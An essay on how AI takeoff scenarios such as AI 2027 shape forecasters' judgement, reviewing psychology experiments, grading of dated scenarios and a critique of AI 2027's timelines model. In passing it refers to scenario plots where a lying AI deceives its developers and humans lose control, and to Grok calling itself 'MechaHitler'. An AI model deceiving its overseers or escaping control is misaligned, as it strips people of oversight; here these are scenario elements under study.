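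On publication day, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the story be treated as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about a fifth of futures would go faster. Most people focused on the year in the title instead. The team added their clarifying note about modes and medians on 22 November 2025. Like the invented forecaster, they could call 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still think it would probably come later.

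In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project team complain that several newspapers compared their old mode with a new median. Comparing the old mode of 2027 with Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030 suggests a delay of more than three years. His previous median was 2028, so about a year of that apparent delay came from comparing two different statistics. The team admit that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. The title *AI 2027* also made the mistake easy because it names a single year.

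Harms predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 and think it was too fast, and wished that the team had warned readers more visibly. If AGI arrives in 2029, or even 2035, that won't show that the invented forecaster was wrong to call 2027 the most likely year. A mode on its own is almost impossible to test, so she has to publish the whole distribution, and preferably forecasts of earlier events too.

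### Finding where two scenarios part

Kokotajlo suggests that two writers can make a vague disagreement specific by looking for the first point where their stories diverge. Harms did this with AI 2027, going through it period by period and noting what he expected instead. He fully agreed about mid-2025. His first objection was to late 2025, when AI 2027 has one company leading its rivals by three to nine months. He expected several companies to stay close, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. In his version, there is no clear leader by August 2027, and China may even be ahead.

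Much of what separates the two stories follows from that first difference. People can check it long before anyone builds AGI by measuring how soon companies match one another's models. Other differences matter less. For example, Harms doubted that China would have stolen the American AI by February 2027, but he thought a Chinese effort to nationalise its own AI companies could provoke much the same American reaction.

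Two writers who try this should therefore look for the first difference between their stories that affects later events. Each can then suppose the other is right about that step and ask whether they would accept the other's ending. If both would, that step is their whole disagreement; otherwise, they also disagree about a later one.

Harms and the AI 2027 team disagree about how events will unfold but expect a similar outcome, since he also thinks that in the most likely story humans lose control, mostly in 2028. Their agreement may be weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be, because Harms works at MIRI, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, did safety research there. People who have learned from the same colleagues may make the same mistakes.

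Kokotajlo hopes a larger collection of scenarios will dispel the illusion of certainty, because readers will see a tree of possible futures instead of a single line. It should help, but readers can't estimate a probability by counting the endings. Suppose five writers all assume there will be no chip shortage. In the invented tree, all five stories end with AI doing most AI research, so a reader who counted endings would think that outcome was certain. If a shortage is in fact 90% likely, the true chance of that outcome is 55%. AI 2027's two endings don't represent even odds either. The team think the race ending is more likely, and Harms thinks the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

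In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projection*, Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy, recommends a different way of covering the possibilities. People start from the quantity that matters and list every development that could make it high and every one that could make it low, and others then criticise the lists repeatedly. If the quantity is the date when AI takes over AI research, a better training method would go on the list of things that could make it earlier, and a chip shortage on the list of things that could make it later. Adding the shortage takes a few seconds, so it can be included even if nobody wants to write a story about it.

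### What one story can establish

A single scenario can show that a path is coherent, which is a good answer to someone who claims the outcome is impossible. But it is only as convincing as its explanation of each step. Marcus complains that AI 2027 never explains how its AI systems produce ever better successors. The story relies partly on synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI. He points out that a computer can create maths problems and check the answers, but nobody can similarly check an answer about how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. A gap like this is a reason to doubt the path, whatever probabilities anyone attaches to it.

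A scenario can also reveal a neglected consequence. An official who hears that reliable lie detectors changed the treaty talks in Kokotajlo's exercise can start thinking about such devices immediately, even if she considers the rest of the game absurd. But she can't learn from the story how likely anyone is to build one, and she needs an estimate before deciding how much to spend on preparing for it. She could get one by asking several forecasters about the device alone, without the coup and the countercoup.

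## Experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement

Psychologists have found good reasons to ask forecasters about the lie detector alone. In experiments since the 1970s, people have judged an event more likely after imagining it, reading about a possible cause of it or seeing it broken into parts. A scenario writer leads her readers to do all three, and does them herself. Yet in one large randomised trial, people who took a short course in developing scenarios made better forecasts than people who took no course.

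### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. They had learned nothing new about the election and knew the scene was hypothetical, as Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic*.

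Carroll attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. On this account, someone who has just pictured Carter winning can easily picture it again, and takes that ease as a sign that he will win. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event produced the effect by creating causal connections in people's minds. Carroll therefore had some students explain the result as well as imagine it, but their answers were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

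In his second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season match, but the two groups did not differ in the record they predicted. Perhaps predicting a record made them think about individual games. Both experiments reported a comparison between people who had imagined opposite outcomes, which doesn't show how far either group moved from what they would have predicted unprompted.

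Imagining an event can also strengthen people's belief that it could happen to them. A book chapter by Reynolds and co-authors describes a 1982 experiment that found this effect in people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested. Vividness and repetition seem to matter too. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 experiment by Karyn Riddle, who assigned students to watch different television programmes. Estimates of how common crime was were higher among the students who saw vivid violence most often.

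An event can also seem less likely because it is hard to think of examples. Kitzmann and Mistele report that Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve had more evidence that they were assertive but rated themselves as less so, apparently because most people struggle to think of more than about eight examples.

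This matters for how scenario writers interpret failed drafts, such as the AI 2027 team's attempts at a safe ending. Frustration could make a safe outcome seem less likely than the reasons for each failure justify. Teams should write down why each draft failed, so that someone who isn't frustrated can judge the reasons.

### Adding a cause

Scenarios also affect the judgement of professional forecasters. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

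The first group's average was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, more than three times as high. These figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The two averages can't both be right, because the chance of a suspension is the chance of a suspension with an invasion plus the chance of one without. A suspension without an invasion would need a probability of −0.33% (0.14% − 0.47%).

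Tversky and Kahneman thought people found it easier to judge how likely the suspension would be if there were an invasion. Suppose a forecaster puts that likelihood at 50% and the chance of an invasion at 0.2%. The chance of both is then 0.1%, but she still has the 50% in mind when she answers, which raises her estimate.

They got similar results with other questions. Students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

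One defence of the forecasters is that the first group might have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these experiments, rules this out, because each group saw only one version of the question and the first group's version did not mention an invasion. But the use of separate groups allows another defence, which is that the question about Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a suspension that the first group had overlooked. If so, the second group would also have given a higher figure for a suspension alone than the first group did, and each forecaster may have been consistent.

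That may explain part of the result in Istanbul, but people also make the error when there is nothing to be reminded of. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students chose a sequence to bet on and would win $25 if it appeared. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one appears too, so the longer one can't be the better bet. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one. The extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

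A motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman convicted of smuggling and ranked several possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When the list included his killing an employee, 23% ranked that as likelier than his being a drug addict. When it included his killing an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked that as likelier, although he could have killed for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive raises the judged probability when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted.

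Scenario writers look for this kind of motive. Readers may find it hard to believe that a government will take over an AI company, but much easier to believe that it will do so because a rival country has stolen the company's models. The theft could be a good reason to expect a takeover sooner, but readers should then raise their estimate of a takeover for any reason, and keep it above their estimate of a takeover caused by theft.

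A small change in the question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. With this wording, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first. The share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55. It fell to 25% when the researchers asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, and to 11% when they made both changes.

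The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when questions are about frequencies. Collins covers the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In the heart attack experiment, using frequencies made the error much less common, but about one student in nine still made it. Frequencies are also harder to use for an event that can happen only once. A forecaster can ask herself in how many of 100 possible futures a government takes over an AI company, but she has to invent those futures, and may invent mostly ones she has read about.

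### Breaking an event into parts

Adding a cause narrows an event. A writer can also describe the same event in more detail without narrowing it at all, and this changes people's estimates too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv a description of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, and exactly one of the four had to happen:

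| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Suppose each of the four outcomes had a ticket that paid $100 if that outcome occurred. Someone who bought all four at the physicians' prices would spend $164 and always get back $100.

To test whether people overestimate whatever they are asked about, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so the students showed no general tendency to overestimate. Overestimation arises when there are more than two outcomes and only one is named. A physician asked about survival for more than ten years sees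 that outcome named, while the other three are grouped together as everything else.

Tversky and Koehler built this into a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, based on how much support each description brings to mind. If s(H) is the support for a possibility H and s(A) is the support for its alternative A, the judged probability of H is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)). Unpacking H into its parts usually brings more support to mind and so raises H's judged probability, while unpacking A lowers it.

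In an invented example, a reader estimates how likely a government is to stop an AI company's next training run. The possibility has support of 2 and its alternative has 6, so she gives it 2/8, or 25%. A writer then asks how likely a government is to stop the run after an accident, after a theft, under public pressure or for any other reason. These are the same events, but support rises to 4, and her estimate becomes 4/10, or 40%. If the writer had instead described many ways the run might go ahead, raising support for the alternative to 10, her estimate would have been 2/12, or about 17%.

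Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the mention of a possibility as a hint that it is likely. They asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equals the last digit of the participant's own telephone number. A random digit gives no hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Redelmeier and colleagues also ran a version in which each doctor saw every option. They asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Some gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The others saw a list with three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which appeared on both lists, was 31% with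 the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

All of these doctors knew that their figures should add up to 100%. That requirement can make estimates coherent, but they will still depend on which possibilities someone has named. A reader who sees three detailed disasters and one line about a good outcome could give four probabilities that add up to 100% and still be too pessimistic.

Descriptions can change decisions as well as estimates. In the same paper, 148 medical students considered a patient with fever and a headache. When the case notes mentioned sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When the notes also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% did. An official who reads a list of ways an AI could escape might similarly become more willing to pay for containment, even if she learns nothing new from the list.

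An expert can also leave out alternatives because she never considers that her whole view of the subject might be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how well political experts predict events. When he broke down their forecasts, he found that they had almost always calculated the odds as if their own interpretation of the world were correct, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Suppose a writer thinks AI has a 90% chance of taking over AI research by 2032 if her view of the technology is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If she is 60% confident in her view, her overall estimate should be 0.6 × 90% plus 0.4 × 20%, or 62%. Her scenario will probably assume throughout that her view is right.

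### When scenario training helped

The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, in which university teams competed to predict world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The forecasters then spent several months estimating the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by the end of 2011.

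In the scenario course, participants learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. They also learned to avoid predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In the probability course, they learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid errors such as overconfidence.

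Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it occurs and 1.62 if it does not. Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Scenario training beat no training, with a difference far too large to put down to chance. Probability training beat scenario training by a smaller but still statistically significant margin. The researchers also reported scores for different stages of the questions that stayed open for at least a month. Some forecasters worked alone, some saw other people's forecasts and some worked in teams. A simple average across these three arrangements gives the following first-year scores:

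| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

On these averages, scenario training helped mainly in the first week and made almost no difference afterwards. That makes sense if the training helps by getting people to think of more possibilities, since news gradually rules most of them out. The advantage of probability training lasted. For the second year, the researchers kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

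This was a strong test, with nearly 1,600 forecasters in these first-year groups and forecasts that were checked against real events. But the course it tested combined imagining futures with warnings about probability, and the warnings might have produced most of the effect. Unlike the AI 2027 team, the forecasters also did not spend months on one long story.

Evidence is weaker for the longer exercises that companies and governments run. Planners often claim that these exercises protect people from tunnel vision (considering only familiar futures) and anchoring (staying too close to their first assumption). In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) describe the evidence for this as mixed. They add that a workshop has time to consider only a few factors and reflects the biases of the experts who run it.

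They propose replacing the workshop with software that works out every outcome reachable within a set number of events. The software started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It produced eight scenarios in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. The set included all three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years. That coverage is encouraging, though the researchers built the model after the wars had begun. A government in 2021 could not have used the scenarios to decide which of the five wars to prepare for first.

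### Why the results differ

In the experiments where scenarios made judgement worse, people usually considered one outcome and then gave one number. Carroll's students imagined one winner, and each group in Istanbul saw one version of the question. The tournament forecasters learned to compare several futures and keep their probabilities consistent, and they saw their accuracy scores. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Imagining a future makes it easier to take seriously, which helps people who had overlooked it but harms the judgement of those who had already given it enough weight.

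Reading several scenarios doesn't by itself stop imagined outcomes from seeming likelier. Someone who has imagined a Carter victory could also imagine a Ford victory, which should reduce Carter's advantage. But both victories might now seem likelier, as each of the four outcomes did to the physicians. The person has to compare the candidates directly and make sure the probabilities add up to 100%. The scenarios also need to conflict on the question the reader cares about. Five stories that all end with governments losing control of AI will give the reader more reasons to expect that outcome without giving any reason to doubt it.

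These experiments were about elections, heart attacks, diplomacy and dice, and the questions in the tournament stayed open for an average of only 102 days, so the results may not apply to superintelligence. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in their research review, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, that experts often give invalid probabilities when they lack relevant data or feedback on how their forecasts turned out. People who forecast superintelligence lack both. Computing research offers little help, since Barnett and colleagues identified five uses of scenarios there, and measuring whether scenarios improve forecasts was not one of them.

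Imagination is unlikely to work differently when the subject is AI, so these effects probably go in the same direction, though their size may differ. Many readers have never pictured a takeoff, and a scenario may do more to make them consider a possibility they had overlooked than it did for Carroll's students, who all knew that either candidate could win. For a researcher who has thought about takeoff every day for years, another vivid story may only make her more confident.

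Researchers could test how scenarios change people's judgement by asking participants for probabilities on AI questions that will be settled within a year. They could then randomly assign each participant to read one scenario, several conflicting scenarios or a plain summary of the same evidence, ask for the probabilities again, and score both sets of answers once the outcomes are known.

### Rules for writers and readers

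Until someone does that, writers can borrow a few precautions from the existing experiments:

1. Write down a probability for each main outcome before starting the story. If a number has risen by the end, name the new argument or fact that raised it. If there isn't one, go back to the earlier number.
2. Estimate the probability of an event on its own before estimating it together with its cause. The second figure must be no higher than the first.
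3. Describe the main rivals to the chosen outcome in about as much detail as the outcome itself. A paragraph on each is enough for this purpose.
4. Give exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%. Then divide the possibilities up differently and try again, because the total can be right while the list is lopsided.
5. Publish these numbers beside the story, and say which of them depend on the writer's general view of AI being correct.

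The fourth rule needs care. Suppose a reader goes through four scenarios on different days and gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, 35% for 2030 to 2034, 40% for 2035 to 2044, and 35% for later or never. These add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 gives about 21%, 25%, 29% and 25%, which add up to 100%. But this assumes that she inflated all four in proportion, and she may have inflated one more than the others because its scenario was better written. She should compare the four periods directly and ask which she would rather bet on.

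Readers can use the first rule too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2030, and after reading AI 2027 she feels it is closer to 30%. When she looks for the reason, she finds that she had never considered how many copies of one system a company could run at once, and she thinks this justifies adding five points. The rest of the increase came from the lying AI, the committee's vote and the bioweapon. These all come after AI has taken over the research, so they aren't evidence about when it will, and she revises her estimate to 15%.

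## How dated AI scenarios have compared with events

Readers can also judge a scenario by comparing it with later events. Most of the dates in *What 2026 looks like* have now passed, and so have the first eighteen months of *AI 2027*. Both contain dozens of claims that readers can mark right or wrong. Judging either scenario as a whole is harder, partly because neither gives probabilities for its events.

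### From a story to a list of claims

A grader first splits the story into separate claims and decides what evidence would settle each one. In AI 2027, the leading company has revenue of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, which can be checked against a reliable revenue figure. In the same part of the story, AI personal assistants struggle to win widespread use. That could be true whether 2% or 20% of adults use them, so the grader has to pick a threshold, preferably before looking up the answer.

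Predictions are easier to compare with events when the forecaster has already graded them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives every prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The following year, its team mark each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss and publish a reason. They have graded 69 predictions this way, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half. The latest ten predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses, so the rate for that year could be anything from 20% to 70%, depending on how much a partial counts. The team grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat partials with suspicion.

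Numerical and descriptive predictions need to be graded differently. A revenue forecast can be 10% too low, but there is no natural way to measure how far China is from having "woken up" to AI. A grader who combines both kinds in one score has to decide how much weight to give each.

The result also needs a baseline, such as a forecast of no change or what other forecasters expected at the time. AI 2027 accurately describes companies training their models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, but companies were already doing this when the scenario came out, so the description deserves almost no credit as a prediction.

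Even a careful grader can't give a story a normal forecasting score such as the Brier score, because that requires a probability and a story only describes events as happening. Suppose a writer includes an event she thinks is 60% likely. If the grader treats it as a 100% forecast, her penalty is 0 if the event occurs and 2 if it doesn't, which averages 0.8 by her own estimate. Her average would have been 0.48 if she had stated the 60%, so the grader would be penalising her for confidence she never claimed. FutureSearch, a forecasting group whose members contributed to AI 2027's timelines research, similarly said in a one-year review that the story was hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many of its details were right or how close they were.

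Writers can fix this by attaching probabilities to a few checkable events. The forum post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does so in five areas, including mathematics and video games. For each area, it lists one task with an estimated chance of about 80% that AI would manage it by the end of the year, and a harder one with an estimated chance of about 20%. If these probabilities are accurate, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Five of each is too few for a precise test, but if AI managed all ten, the estimates were clearly too low.

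### The record of *What 2026 looks like*

Scott Alexander introduced AI 2027 to his readers on Astral Codex Ten by announcing that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. The following six claims include some of them:

| Claim in the 2021 essay | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots become popular with millions of people | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and spread quickly | Right |
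| Models reason through intermediate steps | This became a standard technique | Right |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 | Right event, wrong date |
| AI first matches people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | It beat human players in late 2022 | Right event, wrong date |
| Chatbot hype fades in 2024, and growth slows because most likely users have already joined | Some expectations went unmet, but ChatGPT kept growing fast | Partly right |
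| AI propaganda divides the internet into hostile territories by 2026 | It did not | Wrong |

*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a review of the later scenario, credits the essay with the first two. They are impressive because Kokotajlo wrote more than a year before ChatGPT. The two events he misdated both came much sooner than he expected, whereas AI 2027 has mostly been too fast. One reader thought the claim about hype was exactly right, which is reasonable if it is about disappointed expectations but much less so if it is about the number of users. A grader should therefore split such sentences into separate claims.

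The most systematic outside check is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), whose author graded every prediction for 2022 to 2024. The published totals contain small errors, but the yearly figures add up as follows:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of the claims and clearly wrong on 20%. His success rate fell from 78% in the first year to 50% in the second and 44% in the third. That is a good but far from perfect record for a field that changed so much. It looks slightly better than the State of AI Report's 48%, although the comparison is unfair to both. Kokotajlo was looking up to three years further ahead than a forecaster with a one-year deadline, but a story also has to describe ordinary background developments,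 which are easier to get right than events chosen because they are uncertain.

### Grading AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, compares the speed of AI progress with that in their scenario. It expresses the result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. For example, AI companies in the scenario reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth that much by October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third on a simple count of months.

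Combining their measures, they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, a change that the story has happening after 24 months would take about 37 months (24 divided by 0.65). The takeoff, which the story fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

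The overall figure hides a wide spread:

| Claim | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

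The figure also depends heavily on how the authors averaged their predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they grouped the predictions into categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Their reason is sensible, since most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. But a change due after 24 months would take 41 months at a pace of 58% and only 29 at 84%.

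The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. A reviewer at Second Thoughts took this to mean that the speed-up was 17% of the predicted size. One of AI 2027's authors replied that the figure describes the pace of change, and that it is so low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of where the speed-up started. Suppose, for example, that a scenario has AI making research 1.3 times as fast at the start of a year and 1.6 times as fast at the end. The writers later decide that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. The speed-up has grown by 0.25, which is 83% of the predicted increase of 0.3. But measured from the original starting point of 1.3, it has grown by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted increase.

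Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project blamed its starting estimate on unlucky timing, because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The low score still reflects a real error, since the world was further from automated research than the story claimed, but it is weak evidence of how fast the gap is closing.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of their descriptive claims were on schedule. As the scenario described, coding agents changed programming while agents for everyday tasks disappointed. They were less sure about the claim that AI would stop behaving as alarmingly in public as it had in 2023 and 2024, except when users encouraged it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it, so they listed the incident as a potential counterexample.

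AI 2027's most important descriptive error was to give the leading American company a long advantage over its domestic rivals. Max Harms objected to this soon after publication, and so far he has been closer to the truth. Much of the plot depends on that lead. OpenBrain's committee can consider slowing down because its only close rival is in China. A real company whose American competitors are a month behind would have far less to gain by stopping alone.

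### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. At 75%, AI would be able to automate coding fully by mid-2027, and at 60% by early 2028. The new estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the project had changed what it graded. It had removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and computing forecasts for late 2025. The story had done badly on the first and mostly well on the second. The project had also started to grade AI's effect on research inside companies separately from the effect of publicly available models.

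AI 2027's authors thought its chapter on early 2026, about automated coding, had held up very well, but its chapter on the middle of the year had not. In that chapter, China's leaders bring the country's AI projects together and make acquiring computing power a national priority. The authors believe they would have heard by now if this had happened. They also doubt that the leading American companies are as secure as the fictional OpenBrain, because the companies can't yet protect themselves against their own AI agents.

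The story's estimate that Chinese models are about six months behind may still be right. The blog version of the August update puts the real gap at about seven months, while the forum version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts it at about four and suggests that this may be too small. If six months is roughly right, the story predicted the gap correctly despite being wrong about the policy that was supposed to keep China in the race.

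The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase, but they think AI is obviously more prominent than a year earlier and wonder whether they should have chosen another measure. They may be right, but forecasters are much more likely to question a measure when their forecast was wrong than when it was right, so it is best to keep the original result and report any new measure beside it.

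Other people's forecasts help show which errors were avoidable. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. Their forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about the benchmark but was much more accurate on revenue. Its forecasts also look cautious beside some of those in *2025 in AI predictions*. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

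A rival, more sceptical forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Comparing this forecast with events will be useful only if people agree on what "meaningfully" means. For example, the average estimate among Anthropic staff in April 2026 was that AI made their coding four times as fast, but a sceptic could reply that people still decided what to code.

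Benchmark scores alone can't settle that dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because one thinks the benchmarks mean less.

### An audit of the timelines model

The most thorough criticism of AI 2027 concerned the calculation published to support its date. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through the equations and code. He or she considered the model's basic structure "highly questionable" as well as its numbers.

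The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's data on AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. The forecasters used an 80% success rate, a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They put about 40% probability on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the second doubling would take about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6.

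On this curve, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. In general, the limit equals the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shortens, here 4.5 / 0.1. The horizon after *t* months is 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches 45.

| Doublings | Task length | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
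|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |

Because the curve is so steep near its limit, even large disagreements about the required horizon hardly affect the date. Lifland thought AI would need a horizon of ten working years to be a superhuman coder, 80 times the month and a half that his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought would be enough. Their two dates are less than eight months apart on the accelerating curve, compared with about 28 months if the doublings were steady.

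The starting value has even less influence. An AI that could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach 15 minutes after about 44 months and an infinite horizon a month later. When a Reddit user ran the whole simulation, which also includes slower curves, with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Defenders could fairly answer that nobody would choose this curve for such a weak system. Choosing it is then a judgement about AI in 2025, and they need to explain why the acceleration should begin at that point.

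The 10% figure, by contrast, has a large effect on the limit, which is 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%. The original model nevertheless treated 10% as certain. The argument for it was that long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't, so going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. That is consistent with 10%, since each jump is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about a half. titotal doubts the premise, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. Neither side had measurements that could settle the disagreement.

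The curve's separate allowance for AI speeding up research caused another problem. When titotal ran the allowance backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress 3% to 30% faster. With these speed-ups included, titotal found that the median accelerating curve did not match METR's past data.

Better curves exist, but the data don't show which one to use. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months. Six plausible stories about the same data put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year to a decade away, or never.

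The forecasters preferred their second method, which was supposed to start from AI's progress on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They fitted a curve to the scores, but the code used dates they had chosen themselves instead of the result. titotal also found that a graph shared as AI 2027's prediction had not come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction where the model used 10%. Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative, and the error later affected the grading. METR's 80% horizon has grown at 104% of the pace of a typical run in which the model produces AI 2027's date, but at only 66% of the pace on the shared graph.

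### Corrections and a new model

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the model had important limitations and some outright errors. Fixing all the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median for the first method, using Lifland's numbers, from August 2027 to November 2029. The response rejects the description of the model as "bad", disagrees with most of the criticisms and says that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

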